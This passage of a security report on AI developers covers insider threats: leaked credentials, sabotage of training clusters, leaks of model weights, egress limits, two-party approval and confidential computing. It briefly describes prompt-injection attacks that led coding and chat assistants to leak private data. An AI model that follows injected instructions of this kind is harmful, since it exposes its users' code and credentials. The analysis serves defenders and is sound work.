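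Outsiders can also manipulate an assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers got GitHub's Copilot Chat to leak code and credentials from private repositories. They used prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the assistant will read. Open channels make this easier for an insider, because anyone who can post in them can add text that other people's assistants will read. The security firm PromptArmor reported a flaw of this kind in Slack's own AI feature in 2024, and Slack described its open channels as intended behavior in its reply to that report.

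In an account of a talk given in late 2025, OpenAI said that more than 92% of its technical staff used its coding agent, Codex, and that Codex reviewed every internal pull request. The technology publication Every reports that product managers and sales staff also use Codex to change code on internal systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack. Someone who takes over one of those ChatGPT accounts may also be able to see what the employee can see in Slack, which is similar to how Hacktron reached GitHub.

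Coding agents also give companies a new reason to keep everything readable, because they work better with more context. The newsletter Engineering Leadership describes an engineer who points Codex to related pull requests because they contain earlier discussions and decisions as well as code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which agents wrote all the code. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and how to make that legible to it. The project produced about a million lines in five months, and the team treated the repository as its official record of what it knew, according to a summary on daily.dev. A team that works like this writes down decisions that people used to carry in their heads, which helps agents and new colleagues but also makes the repository more useful to anyone who steals it.

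### Fixes, and what they disrupt

The most direct fix is to put sensitive code in separate repositories. Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code from different trust boundaries may not belong in one monorepo. After a split, a stolen account gives access to only one or a few projects. But engineers can no longer update a component everywhere with a single change. They have to publish a new version and wait for other teams to adopt it. Someone who notices a fault can't trace it into a repository they don't have access to. Teams that can't see each other's tools will build their own, and a bug that one team fixes may remain in another team's copy.

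Deciding when to restrict access is harder. A small experiment looks much like the dozens around it, so it will probably stay in the open repository until someone sees that it works. Moving it to a closed repository then leaves earlier versions in the monorepo's history and on colleagues' laptops. A company can instead start every experiment in a closed space, but it will then miss chance suggestions from other teams that might have improved the idea. OpenAI says it separates much of its most sensitive work and keeps the rest together. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as someone spots the valuable experiments early.

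Permission-aware search limits assistants and search tools to documents that the person asking is allowed to open. The system keeps a list of who may open each document, and it has to remove the ones that person can't open before the assistant reads anything, because an assistant that has read a secret may reveal it in a paraphrase. Summaries need the same protection as the documents they're based on, because they can contain the same secrets.

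For researchers, the main drawback of restricting access is that they can no longer trust an empty search result. Someone who looks for earlier attempts at an idea and finds none can't tell whether nobody has tried it or the attempt is in a restricted project. They may spend weeks and a lot of computing power repeating a failure. The company could show a notice that a restricted result exists, with the name of someone to ask, but an insider could use such notices to work out which secret projects exist and what they are about.

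Permission-aware search also enforces only the permissions that a company has set, so a document opened to all staff by mistake will still show up in everyone's results. Someone first has to go through years of documents and channels and decide who should see them. The security team can use AI assistants to look for likely mistakes, but the owners will still need to confirm them, and many owners will have left the company.

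Making access expire removes leftover permissions without such a review. At RAND's third level, the system grants or denies each request based on facts such as a person's role, current project, location and device. When a researcher changes projects, the old access ends automatically. But the researcher may still need it, for example to explain an odd result from last spring to colleagues. If renewing access takes a day, people will put off such questions or answer from memory, but if it takes one click, they will renew everything out of habit and few leftover permissions will expire.

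Short-lived tokens are harder to use with agents that run for hours. Plumb notes that software connected to GitHub can use tokens that expire after an hour, which gives a thief little time to use a stolen one. The Codex run in OpenAI's talk lasted about 12 hours and would have needed a dozen such tokens. Renewing them automatically would let a hijacked agent keep its access for as long as it runs, but requiring a person to approve each renewal would stop an overnight job soon after staff leave.

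Avakian advises starting with the credential an agent uses and establishing what it can read, what it can change and which other systems it can reach. Each agent should have its own identity, with the narrowest permissions its task allows, rather than an employee's full access. OpenAI appears to do something similar for tools its staff build. In StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*, an engineering manager describes a security review of tools before they go company-wide, which considers least privilege and how much damage a failure could do. But an agent with narrow permissions can't answer questions that span several projects, which are often the ones researchers most want help with. Researchers will be tempted to connect a personal account with wider access, so the company has to watch for that too.

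Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place need-to-know sharing at their second level and describe that level's operational burden as minimal. This may be true for a company whose teams already keep their code separate, but it probably understates the work for one that has built its tools and habits around a monorepo and open channels. That company has to divide the code, sort the documents and rebuild the software that depended on both. It would do better to start by restricting agents' permissions and removing access that people no longer use, because researchers would hardly notice the loss. Dividing the code protects more, but it also takes away more of what researchers valued about having it all in one place.

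## Shared notebooks, stored passwords and open training clusters

Splitting up a repository protects only the code in it. Researchers also try out ideas in notebooks, record results in experiment trackers and train models on clusters that several teams use at once. Anyone with access to these may find data, results and working passwords. On a cluster, one person may also be able to damage another's experiment.

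### What people share when they share a notebook

Research notebooks are documents that combine code, its results and written notes. Jupyter is the best-known program for making them. A researcher types a few lines of code into a box, runs them, and sees a table or chart underneath. A background program keeps the loaded data in memory, so the researcher can try many versions of a chart without reloading the data.

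Saving a notebook normally saves its output too. Someone who sends a colleague a notebook to show how they cleaned some text may also send fifty rows of that text, or sample answers from an unreleased model. Deleting the code that printed a table doesn't remove the table until someone runs that cell again. The owner of the data can restrict the original files without knowing that these copies exist.

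Shared notebooks can spread credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. A notebook often has to log in to the company's storage before it can load anything, and the quickest way is to paste a key into the first cell. An error message can also print a password in the output. Deleting a credential later does little good if a repository keeps earlier versions of the notebook. Many keys work for anyone who has them, so when a colleague runs a copy of the notebook, the storage system logs the name of the person who pasted the key.

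A notebook file often isn't enough to repeat the work, which is a drawback of telling researchers to share only clean copies, with no results or keys in them. For *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues tried to run more than 860,000 notebooks from GitHub. About 24% ran without an error, and only about 4% gave the same results as before. Missing software and missing files caused many of the failures.

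Researchers therefore have a good reason to let a colleague into the running notebook instead. The colleague then works inside the owner's session and can usually open every file and service the owner can. The systems behind the notebook record the colleague's actions under the owner's name.

### Experiment trackers

An experiment tracker is a service that records every training run. Weights & Biases and MLflow are two common ones. A researcher adds a few lines to the training code, and the tracker stores the settings, code version and measures of progress, often along with everything the program printed. Some teams store checkpoints there too. Colleagues can then compare hundreds of runs, including failed ones, on one web page.

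This record may be worth more to a thief than the code. A team might do 400 short runs to find good settings for a new training method, each taking 500 hours on one GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. At $2 an hour, the runs would cost $400,000. A table of the settings and final scores would probably fit in a megabyte. Even RAND's example of a limit on outgoing data, 400 kilobytes an hour, would delay the theft of the table by less than three hours.

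Trackers also collect credentials by accident. If someone starts a run with a command that contains a password, the tracker may store the whole command. The training job also needs a key to report its progress, and researchers often use their personal key, which can also read the results of every project they belong to. This gives a job that only needs to send numbers to one page access to years of experiments.

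The obvious fix is to give each job a key that can only add results to its own project, and to let people see only their own projects' runs. The keys create very little extra work for researchers once someone has set them up. Limiting which runs people can see stops them from comparing results across teams, which is what made the tracker useful, so a company may prefer to start with the keys.

### How many credentials leak

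In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published its *Exposure Report*, which found verified credential leaks at 65% of the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Ordinary scanners mostly check the current files in a company's public repositories. Wiz also searched the repositories' history, including deleted copies, and the personal accounts of staff and contributors, and looked for types of key that older scanners don't recognize.

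One unnamed company left a key to about 1,000 private models in a deleted copy of a repository. It also leaked keys to its Weights & Biases account. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* adds that nearly half of Wiz's warnings to companies either didn't reach them or got no response.

Wiz's 65% figure probably covers only some of the 50 companies on its list, perhaps those with a presence on GitHub, because no whole number out of 50 comes to 65%. A company also counts the same whether it leaked one minor key or a hundred important ones, and Wiz has a commercial interest in alarming results. Still, Wiz checked the leaks it counted, and its search of public pages would have missed any in private notebooks and chat.

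Lasso Security, which sells protection for language models, published an earlier study in December 2023. The company searched GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and data, for text that looked like Hugging Face keys. It tested each one and found 1,681 that worked, with access to the accounts of 723 organizations. Of these, 655 could change files as well as read them, and 77 could do so in an organization's account. A thief with one of those 77 could have altered a model that other people download.

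The newest figures come from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools that find leaked credentials. GitGuardian scans all public code changes on GitHub, whoever makes them, and found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Most of these probably belong to AI companies' customers, so the figure is weak evidence about the companies' own habits.

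The Hacker News (2026) reports that 29 million credentials of all kinds were leaked, up 34%. But GitGuardian also counted 42.7% more public code changes that year, so leaks per change fell by about 6%. Leaks of keys for AI services were an exception, growing much faster than the number of code changes.

GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People are evidently less careful when they expect only colleagues to read their work. If the internal rate held at an AI developer, and the leaks were spread randomly across repositories, someone who could read ten internal repositories would have a 98% chance of finding at least one credential. Some of the credentials would no longer work, but an insider might need only one that does to reach a system that the access list was supposed to keep them out of.

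A single key can also give access to far more than its owner intended. In 2023, Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had posted a link on GitHub to share training data. They had meant to share one folder, but the storage service let them create a link containing a key to the whole account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The key also allowed anyone to change or delete the files.

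Companies can keep credentials out of notebooks by using a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and supplies them to approved people and programs. The notebook then contains only the credential's name. Researchers lose a little time setting this up for each project, and a notebook they send to a colleague won't run until the colleague has their own permission. Scanning internal files for credentials is easier for researchers, but someone still has to cancel each exposed key and repair every program that used it. The Hacker News describes this cleanup as the industry's persistent weak point.

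### How researchers share a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of machines with GPUs, linked by a fast network. A program called a scheduler assigns researchers' jobs to free machines. Because the hardware is expensive, companies want every machine busy, and the simplest way to keep them busy is to let any job run on any machine and reach any file it might need. This largely removes least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access their task needs.

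Files usually sit on a shared file system that every machine can read, so a team can start a run on one set of machines and continue it on another without moving any data. Researchers often make their folders open to the group, and sometimes writable, so that a colleague can fix a broken script while they sleep. Many jobs may also load the same software from one shared folder. If too many people can write to that folder, any of them can change how everyone's experiments run. An ordinary file system records a file's owner and the time of the last change, but not who made the change.

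Some teams also use a group account, which avoids arguments about who owns a file or a running job. If twelve people know the password, the log can't show which of them took an action. Behavioral monitoring also works badly, because the software learns their combined habits, and almost anything one of them does will look normal. When someone leaves, the team has to change the password for everybody, which it may put off or forget.

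Researchers like to run their jobs in containers, which package a program with the software it needs so that it behaves the same on any machine. Inside the container, the researcher often has administrator rights and can install a new library without asking anyone. In a carelessly configured cluster, those rights also apply to the shared disk attached to the container. The researcher can then open other people's files, and any files the researcher creates appear to belong to the administrator.

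A company may also run all jobs under one service identity, an account that belongs to a program. The scheduler then runs every researcher's jobs as, for example, "trainer". This account needs every permission that any job might need, so on a cluster with 40 projects, a job for one project can read the data of all 40. The storage log will record that "trainer" read a checkpoint at 2:14 a.m. To find the person responsible, an investigator has to match that time and machine with the scheduler's records. This works if the scheduler recorded who submitted the job and no other job was running on the machine, but it may not if several people's jobs were running there.

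### Damage from inside the cluster

A person with this kind of access can sabotage work as well as steal it. The best-known alleged case of sabotage was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Fortune (2024), the company confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for "maliciously" interfering with model training. Online posts claimed that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial projects, according to TechNode (2024).

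The company then sued the intern, Tian Keyu. It alleged that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported that November.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $69,000) for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's much larger claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in October 2026. Bloomberg, which had seen a ruling, reported that Tian also had to give up his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether he had to give up the wages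 in addition to that sum.

Tian admits to some of the accusations. In an October 2026 podcast, he described stopping or stalling one other intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said this intern had been shutting down other people's jobs and that complaints to the team leader had changed nothing. He denies touching anyone else's experiments.

Former colleagues replied with a long written statement alleging that from March to July 2024 Tian altered software that other people's training depended on, causing two projects to fail in ways that looked like ordinary faults. The first was a small research project with fewer than 100 GPUs, and the second was a major video-generation effort. According to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a commentary very critical of Tian, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to deal with the failures, and Tian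 attended the meetings where they discussed the causes.

Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's training jobs, so that much is well established. How long he did it, how many projects it affected and why he did it remain in dispute. 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of three people who signed the statement and found links to ByteDance and the video project. This makes them plausible witnesses but doesn't confirm their claims, and they have reason to be angry. Tian has since raised nearly $30 million for his own company, which gives him a motive to play the matter down.

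Even if Tian's version of the dispute is entirely right, the team had an access problem, because two of its interns could each stop other people's jobs. Interns ran several of the group's projects, and Tian was in charge of one that used over a thousand GPUs. The team may therefore have had to give them a lot of access, but that access didn't have to include control over their colleagues' work.

The case also shows why sabotage is hard to notice. Large training runs often fail. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on a thousand GPUs would stop about once every two days. The former colleagues say that, at worst, the video project's runs couldn't last two or three hours. Such frequent failures would be suspicious on a cluster of roughly a thousand GPUs, but new code also crashes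 often, and the team spent months looking for an innocent explanation.

According to the statement, someone finally noticed altered code on one machine, by chance, on July 30. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had been on it. The next day, a colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder. Individual logins helped a great deal once the team knew where to look, but a login record shows only that an account was on a machine, not which files the person changed. A protected log of changes to the shared software would have been stronger evidence and could have alerted the team in the spring.

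A separate case in Beijing, which has a clearer outcome, involved an engineer surnamed Wang in a department that made short AI dramas. His company had moved the department's data to a new cluster and told staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one. Everyone acknowledged the message, but nobody disabled Wang's login. On September 3, 2024, he used it to enter the old cluster, failed to find his own department's folder, ordered the system to delete everything in a folder belonging to the AI games department, and went home.

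The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before staff traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). It affected about 89 terabytes, including models and training data, and halted the department's projects. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and he lost his appeal in June 2026. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's top prosecutor's office, calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

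Simple measures would have prevented most of this loss. The company could have closed the old accounts on the day it moved the data. If other departments needed to read the games folder, it could have let them do so without letting them delete it. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, an alert within the first hour would have saved more than 90% of the data.

### NIST's alternative design

AI developers can adapt existing designs for safer clusters, because universities and government laboratories have long run supercomputers for people who don't know or trust each other. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, describes a design for such systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2024.

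Guo and colleagues divide the system into four zones. Users log in and transfer files through an access zone. Their jobs run in a computing zone, and a storage zone holds the data. Administrators control everything from a management zone that ordinary users can't enter. A thief who steals a researcher's account can still misuse the jobs and files that the account can reach, but can't easily take over the scheduler or rewrite the logs. Guo and colleagues also recommend cleaning machines between jobs so that one user can't find what another left behind.

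NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) turns the design into more specific rules and lists large-scale AI training among these systems' uses. It appeared as a draft in May 2025. According to NIST's summary, the overlay adapts 60 security controls to supercomputers from a standard set for systems of moderate sensitivity. That standard set includes least privilege and logging the use of administrator powers.

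An AI developer could set up its cluster so that each job runs under the account of the person who submitted it and can reach only that person's projects. Teams could still share folders, but each member would log in separately. Researchers could keep administrator rights inside their containers if the system treated them as ordinary users everywhere else, which modern container software allows. Only a few people would be able to change the software that all jobs load, and a second person would approve each change.

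The last of these rules would bother researchers most. Someone who needs a newer version of a common library would have to wait for the maintainers or put a private copy in a container. Security logging can also slow training, because a job may read millions of small files and recording every read could leave expensive GPUs waiting for data. A developer can reduce this problem by logging every change to shared software and each time a job opens a sensitive dataset, but not each file the job reads.

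None of this stops a researcher from misusing a project they work on, but it makes the log much more likely to contain the name of the person responsible.

### Rerunning a colleague's experiment

An ordinary task illustrates the burden on researchers. In this invented example, Ana wants to repeat Tomas's training run from last month with one setting changed. She needs his code, his data and the existing checkpoint his run started from.

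| Stage | Open access | Least privilege | Added steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the settings | Ana opens the run in the tracker | Ana asks for the record, Tomas approves, and she opens it | 2 |
| Prepare the software | She copies Tomas's folder | She copies the recorded version of the code and builds a new container | 1 |
| Reach the data and checkpoint | Nothing to do, since everyone can read them | She asks for both in one request, and the owner of each approves | 3 |
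| Run the job | She changes the setting and starts the job under the team's account | She gets a temporary credential in her own name, changes the setting and starts the job | 1 |
| Share the result | Nothing to do | She gives Tomas access to the new run | 1 |

With open access, Ana takes four steps without anyone's help and could have the job running in ten minutes. Least privilege adds eight steps. Her own extra steps might take half an hour, but three of the eight are approvals by other people. She has to see Tomas's record before she knows which data and checkpoint to ask for, so she can't request all three approvals at once. If each person takes half a working day to answer, and the last two answer at the same time, the job starts a day late.

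Most of the delay disappears if Ana and Tomas work on the same project. The system can then give every member access to the project's records, data and checkpoints, which removes six of the added steps. The program that starts the job can automatically handle the remaining two, the new container and the temporary credential. Ana would hardly notice the difference, but the log would record what she used under her own name, and she couldn't damage Tomas's folder by mistake.

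Building a new container also means that if Tomas fixed something in his folder months ago and never recorded it, Ana's run will fail or give a different result. She will probably lose an afternoon finding out why. With open access, she would have copied the fix without knowing about it, and the team might have published a result that nobody else could repeat.

If Ana works on a different project, all eight steps remain. Tomas's team could agree to answer such requests within an hour, or run the changed experiment for her and send back only the result. The second option would keep the team's methods from her, but it would take Tomas's time.

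## Copying and sharing model weights

When one researcher reruns another's experiment, they may save a new copy of the model's weights to another disk. Researchers have good reasons to make these copies but often forget to delete them. Because a thief needs only one copy, the weights are about as secure as the least protected copy.

### How one model becomes many files

Copies of a model's weights start to accumulate during training. Large runs crash often and have to restart from the last checkpoint, so developers save checkpoints frequently. A 60-day run that saves one every two hours produces 720. The team will probably delete most of them to save space, but if it keeps one a day to study how the model's abilities developed, 60 copies remain. The last few will be nearly as capable as the one the run ends with. They also predate the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests,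 so a thief wouldn't have to remove the refusals.

More people need copies once the training run ends. Each attempt to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) produces a new set of weights. Testers and interpretability researchers load the model onto their own machines. Engineers make compressed versions, which store each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) less precisely so that the model runs on fewer chips. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, but 500 gigabytes at four bits each. The smaller files are easier for both researchers and thieves to move, and RAND points out that four-bit versions still perform decently.

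Some copies of the weights leave the developer's premises. Cloud companies host the models behind a developer's public service, and some customers and testing partners run a model on their own machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the company that hosts them. Anthropic requires hosts to match its own controls, including protections against insiders, but it can't supervise a host's staff as closely as its own.

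Every copy needs the same protection as the original, and copies that researchers make for convenience are the least likely to get it. Suppose a developer has ten copies. Nine are in well-guarded stores, each with a 0.1% chance of theft in a year, and the tenth is on a forgotten test server with a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is about 5.9%. Deleting the forgotten copy would cut that to 0.9%, while making the other nine perfectly safe would only cut it to 5%.

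Outsiders don't know how many copies of their model weights developers keep. RAND's second security level accounts for the possibility that researchers have copied weights to servers that nobody tracks. It requires developers to either block copies that break their storage rules or regularly search their networks for them.

### Two leaks by trusted recipients

Meta announced its LLaMA models on February 24, 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil society groups, under a noncommercial license. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page.

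The four models had 118 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 236 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in just over five hours. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, but it couldn't recall files from people's computers. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company kept its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

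In June 2023 the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what had stopped them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own machines instead of giving them a copy. Meta's approval process checked who people were, but an approved researcher received the complete file and could do anything with it. By Nevo's arithmetic, a long enough list of recipients will probably include someone who shares the file.

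The Mistral leak began on January 28, 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unexplained model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked model was a compressed version of an old one, yet it came close to GPT-4 on at least one test. Within days, someone had also posted an uncompressed version.

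Mistral had chosen the customer but probably had no say in which of the customer's employees could open the file. Mensch said the leaked copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. A developer that gives each customer a different mark can trace a leak to its source. That may make people more careful, but the developer still can't get the model back.

Neither case was a theft of a closed frontier model. Mistral had built its model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made public. The two leaks are therefore little evidence of how well developers protect the weights they keep private.

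### Fewer copies, and use without reading

At RAND's third security level, a developer keeps its weights in a few central stores, perhaps one each for training, research and the public-facing service. Researchers can't make further copies themselves. If senior staff approve a full copy, for instance for a new data center, it stays under the same access system.

Teams can avoid some copies by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small add-on file, often less than 1% of the model's size. Ten teams can then share one guarded copy of the model, each keeping only an add-on that is of little use without it. LoRA doesn't suit every experiment, because a small add-on can't always capture what a long training run would change.

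A developer can also put a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to use, and raise an alarm if someone opens it. Many of RAND's experts thought such decoys were ineffective, but Anthropic uses decoys of some kind.

With a central store, researchers can no longer make a quick copy of the weights before trying something risky. The people who run the store therefore need to answer requests quickly. If each request takes a day, researchers will keep private copies just in case, which defeats the store's purpose.

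Most people who use a model never need access to its weights. A program on a guarded server can load the weights, take in text and send back text, as commercial services do. Fine-tuning can work in a similar way. RAND describes an interface with two functions. The first runs a researcher's input through the model and returns the result. The researcher then works out how the result should have differed, and the second function passes that correction back through the model. The server can then update the weights without the researcher reading them.

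Such an interface is hard to design well. Even if a function returns only a single weight, someone could copy a whole model by calling it a trillion times. A model's ordinary answers can also reveal a little about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models through the public service. RAND therefore wants the security team to review every function that touches the weights and certify that people can't easily use it to extract them.

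A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it can't take back copied weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light in April 2026, in which a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The flaw had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Although the contractors could have done harm before then, they had no model to run once the key stopped working.

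Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with about 40 companies. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made unauthorized use almost inevitable. If Anthropic had sent each company the weights instead, a single dishonest person among those thousands might have been able to make the model permanently public.

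### Two-party authorization in practice

Some staff need direct access to weights, and two-party authorization prevents any of them from getting it alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's system, in which an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason for the request and waits for a second person to approve it. The permission expires automatically. Someone who stole an employee's password would still need the key and would have to convince a colleague that the request made sense.

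OpenAI had described a similar rule in June 2024, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held its sensitive research weights.

A dishonest researcher can get access to the weights approved more easily than an outsider, because the researcher often has a genuine reason to ask. If 30 people each make two requests a week, their colleagues have to judge more than 3,000 a year. Almost all of these will be honest, so tired approvers will tend to click "approve" without much thought. A developer can reduce the number by letting routine jobs use the weights through a restricted program, so that people judge only the unusual requests. Even then a plausible lie may work, and Anthropic didn't claim that its 2025 standard would stop insiders who could request access to the weights.

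Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights, and uses its model Claude to help with routine reviews. The company acknowledged that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and a single exception is enough for an insider to get around them if it applies to a job they control.

### What an egress limit buys

If someone gets past the approvals, an egress limit slows down the theft. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying the same file takes about 93 days.

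| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 terabyte) | Four-bit version (500 gigabytes) | A quarter of the four-bit version (125 gigabytes) | Two pages of text (10 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes | Instant |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours | Instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days | Under a tenth of a second |
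| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 36 years | 90 seconds |

According to RAND, even a quarter of a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many large models consist partly of separate components called experts.

Limiting how fast data can leave its network gives a developer more time to notice the theft of model weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the whole file in less than an hour. At 1 megabit per second, a security team that checks for unusual traffic once a week would catch the thief while the thief had less than 8% of the file.

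That assumes the team recognizes the theft when it checks. Against a patient state, a limit that sounds strict may be far too loose. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months, long enough to send out 4.6 terabytes at 1 megabit per second. Keeping a thief below 125 gigabytes over that time would require a limit of about 27 kilobits per second.

Extra copies also weaken a limit on how fast data can be sent out, so the limit has to cover the combined output of every site that holds the weights. If ten data centers hold the same weights and each can send out 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and have the whole file in just over nine days.

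The same problem affects quotas for individuals. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take a terabyte, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes in a year, more than the entire four-bit version. That is also 60 times RAND's example of an overall limit, 1% of the file a year. A developer that wanted both individual quotas and that overall limit would need much smaller quotas or a much larger model.

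Egress limits are hardest to apply to the servers that answer customers. A public service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out a terabyte in less than three days. The developer can't cap this traffic tightly without turning customers away, but it can look for large amounts of unreadable output, which might be disguised weights.

In *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic disclosed that it had introduced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems. It called the limits preliminary and didn't publish the rate. It expected eventually to lower the rate enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, which implies that the rate wasn't yet that low. The project had already been useful, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic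 added that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and it promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI's 2024 account described a different control, which let its research systems send data only to approved internet addresses. This stops a thief from uploading a file to an unknown server, but it doesn't limit how much data can go to an approved one. A developer can use both controls together.

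Anthropic's *Risk Reports* of February and August 2026 both cover weight security. A blogger's review, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), links changes in the August version to concern about models' hacking abilities. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some information about current protections, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees receive the complete version, which helps them understand the company's plans but also lets a dishonest employee study the defenses. At RAND's fourth level, the company would treat important details of its weight security as sensitive and store them securely.

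No practical egress limit can stop an insider from stealing a technique. A limit low enough to block two pages of text describing it would also block almost all legitimate work, and the insider could still remember the main idea.

### Encrypted computation

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is on a disk or crossing a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. At that point, someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them from its memory. One way to prevent this is confidential computing, in which the hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read.

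In the design RAND recommends, the protected area creates the key that unlocks the weights and never releases it. The protected area runs only code that the developer has checked and digitally signed. This code can send out the model's answers, but not the weights or the key. The design would help most at cloud companies, because their administrators could run the machines without being able to read the weights.

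RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a good next step. In mid-2024, however, RAND judged that the technology wasn't ready for production use on AI chips and noted that it didn't protect against people with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent server processors.

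Confidential computing also suits finished models better than experiments. A company can carefully review the code for a public-facing service because that code changes fairly slowly, but a researcher may change an experiment twenty times in an afternoon and can't wait for a review each time.

### Research that needs the weights themselves

Much research doesn't require access to the model weights. People who write prompts, build agents or measure how well a model answers questions can work through a text interface, and so can most outside testers. Some testers also want to know what a model could do without its refusals. They need to fine-tune it, but they can do that through an interface without copying the weights.

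Interpretability researchers often need to take out more data than RAND's quota of one gigabyte a month allows. Many of them study activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes text. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, its activations take up 2 megabytes per token. Under the quota, a researcher could take out the activations for only 500 tokens a month, roughly a page of text.

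The researcher can instead run the analysis next to the weights and export only the results. RAND describes a server with one channel for sending in code and data and a second, strictly limited channel for getting results out. A chart might take 100 kilobytes, so the same quota would cover 10,000 charts a month. But researchers would have to decide in advance which results they need, and they couldn't load the raw numbers into tools on their laptops.

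A smaller group needs to read or change individual weights. It includes engineers who compress models or make them run efficiently on new chips, researchers who edit particular weights to see what happens, and some interpretability researchers. They could use an isolated network, where they can run any code and read any value but can't connect to the outside or bring in phones or storage devices. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though more expensive and harder to extend to many people.

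Researchers can develop and debug a method on a small or public model, with full access and all their usual tools, and use the isolated network only for the final experiments. This works less well when the behavior they want to study appears only in the largest models. They also still have to protect their code, because the method may be worth stealing even if the small model is not.

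## Conversation, publication and changing employers

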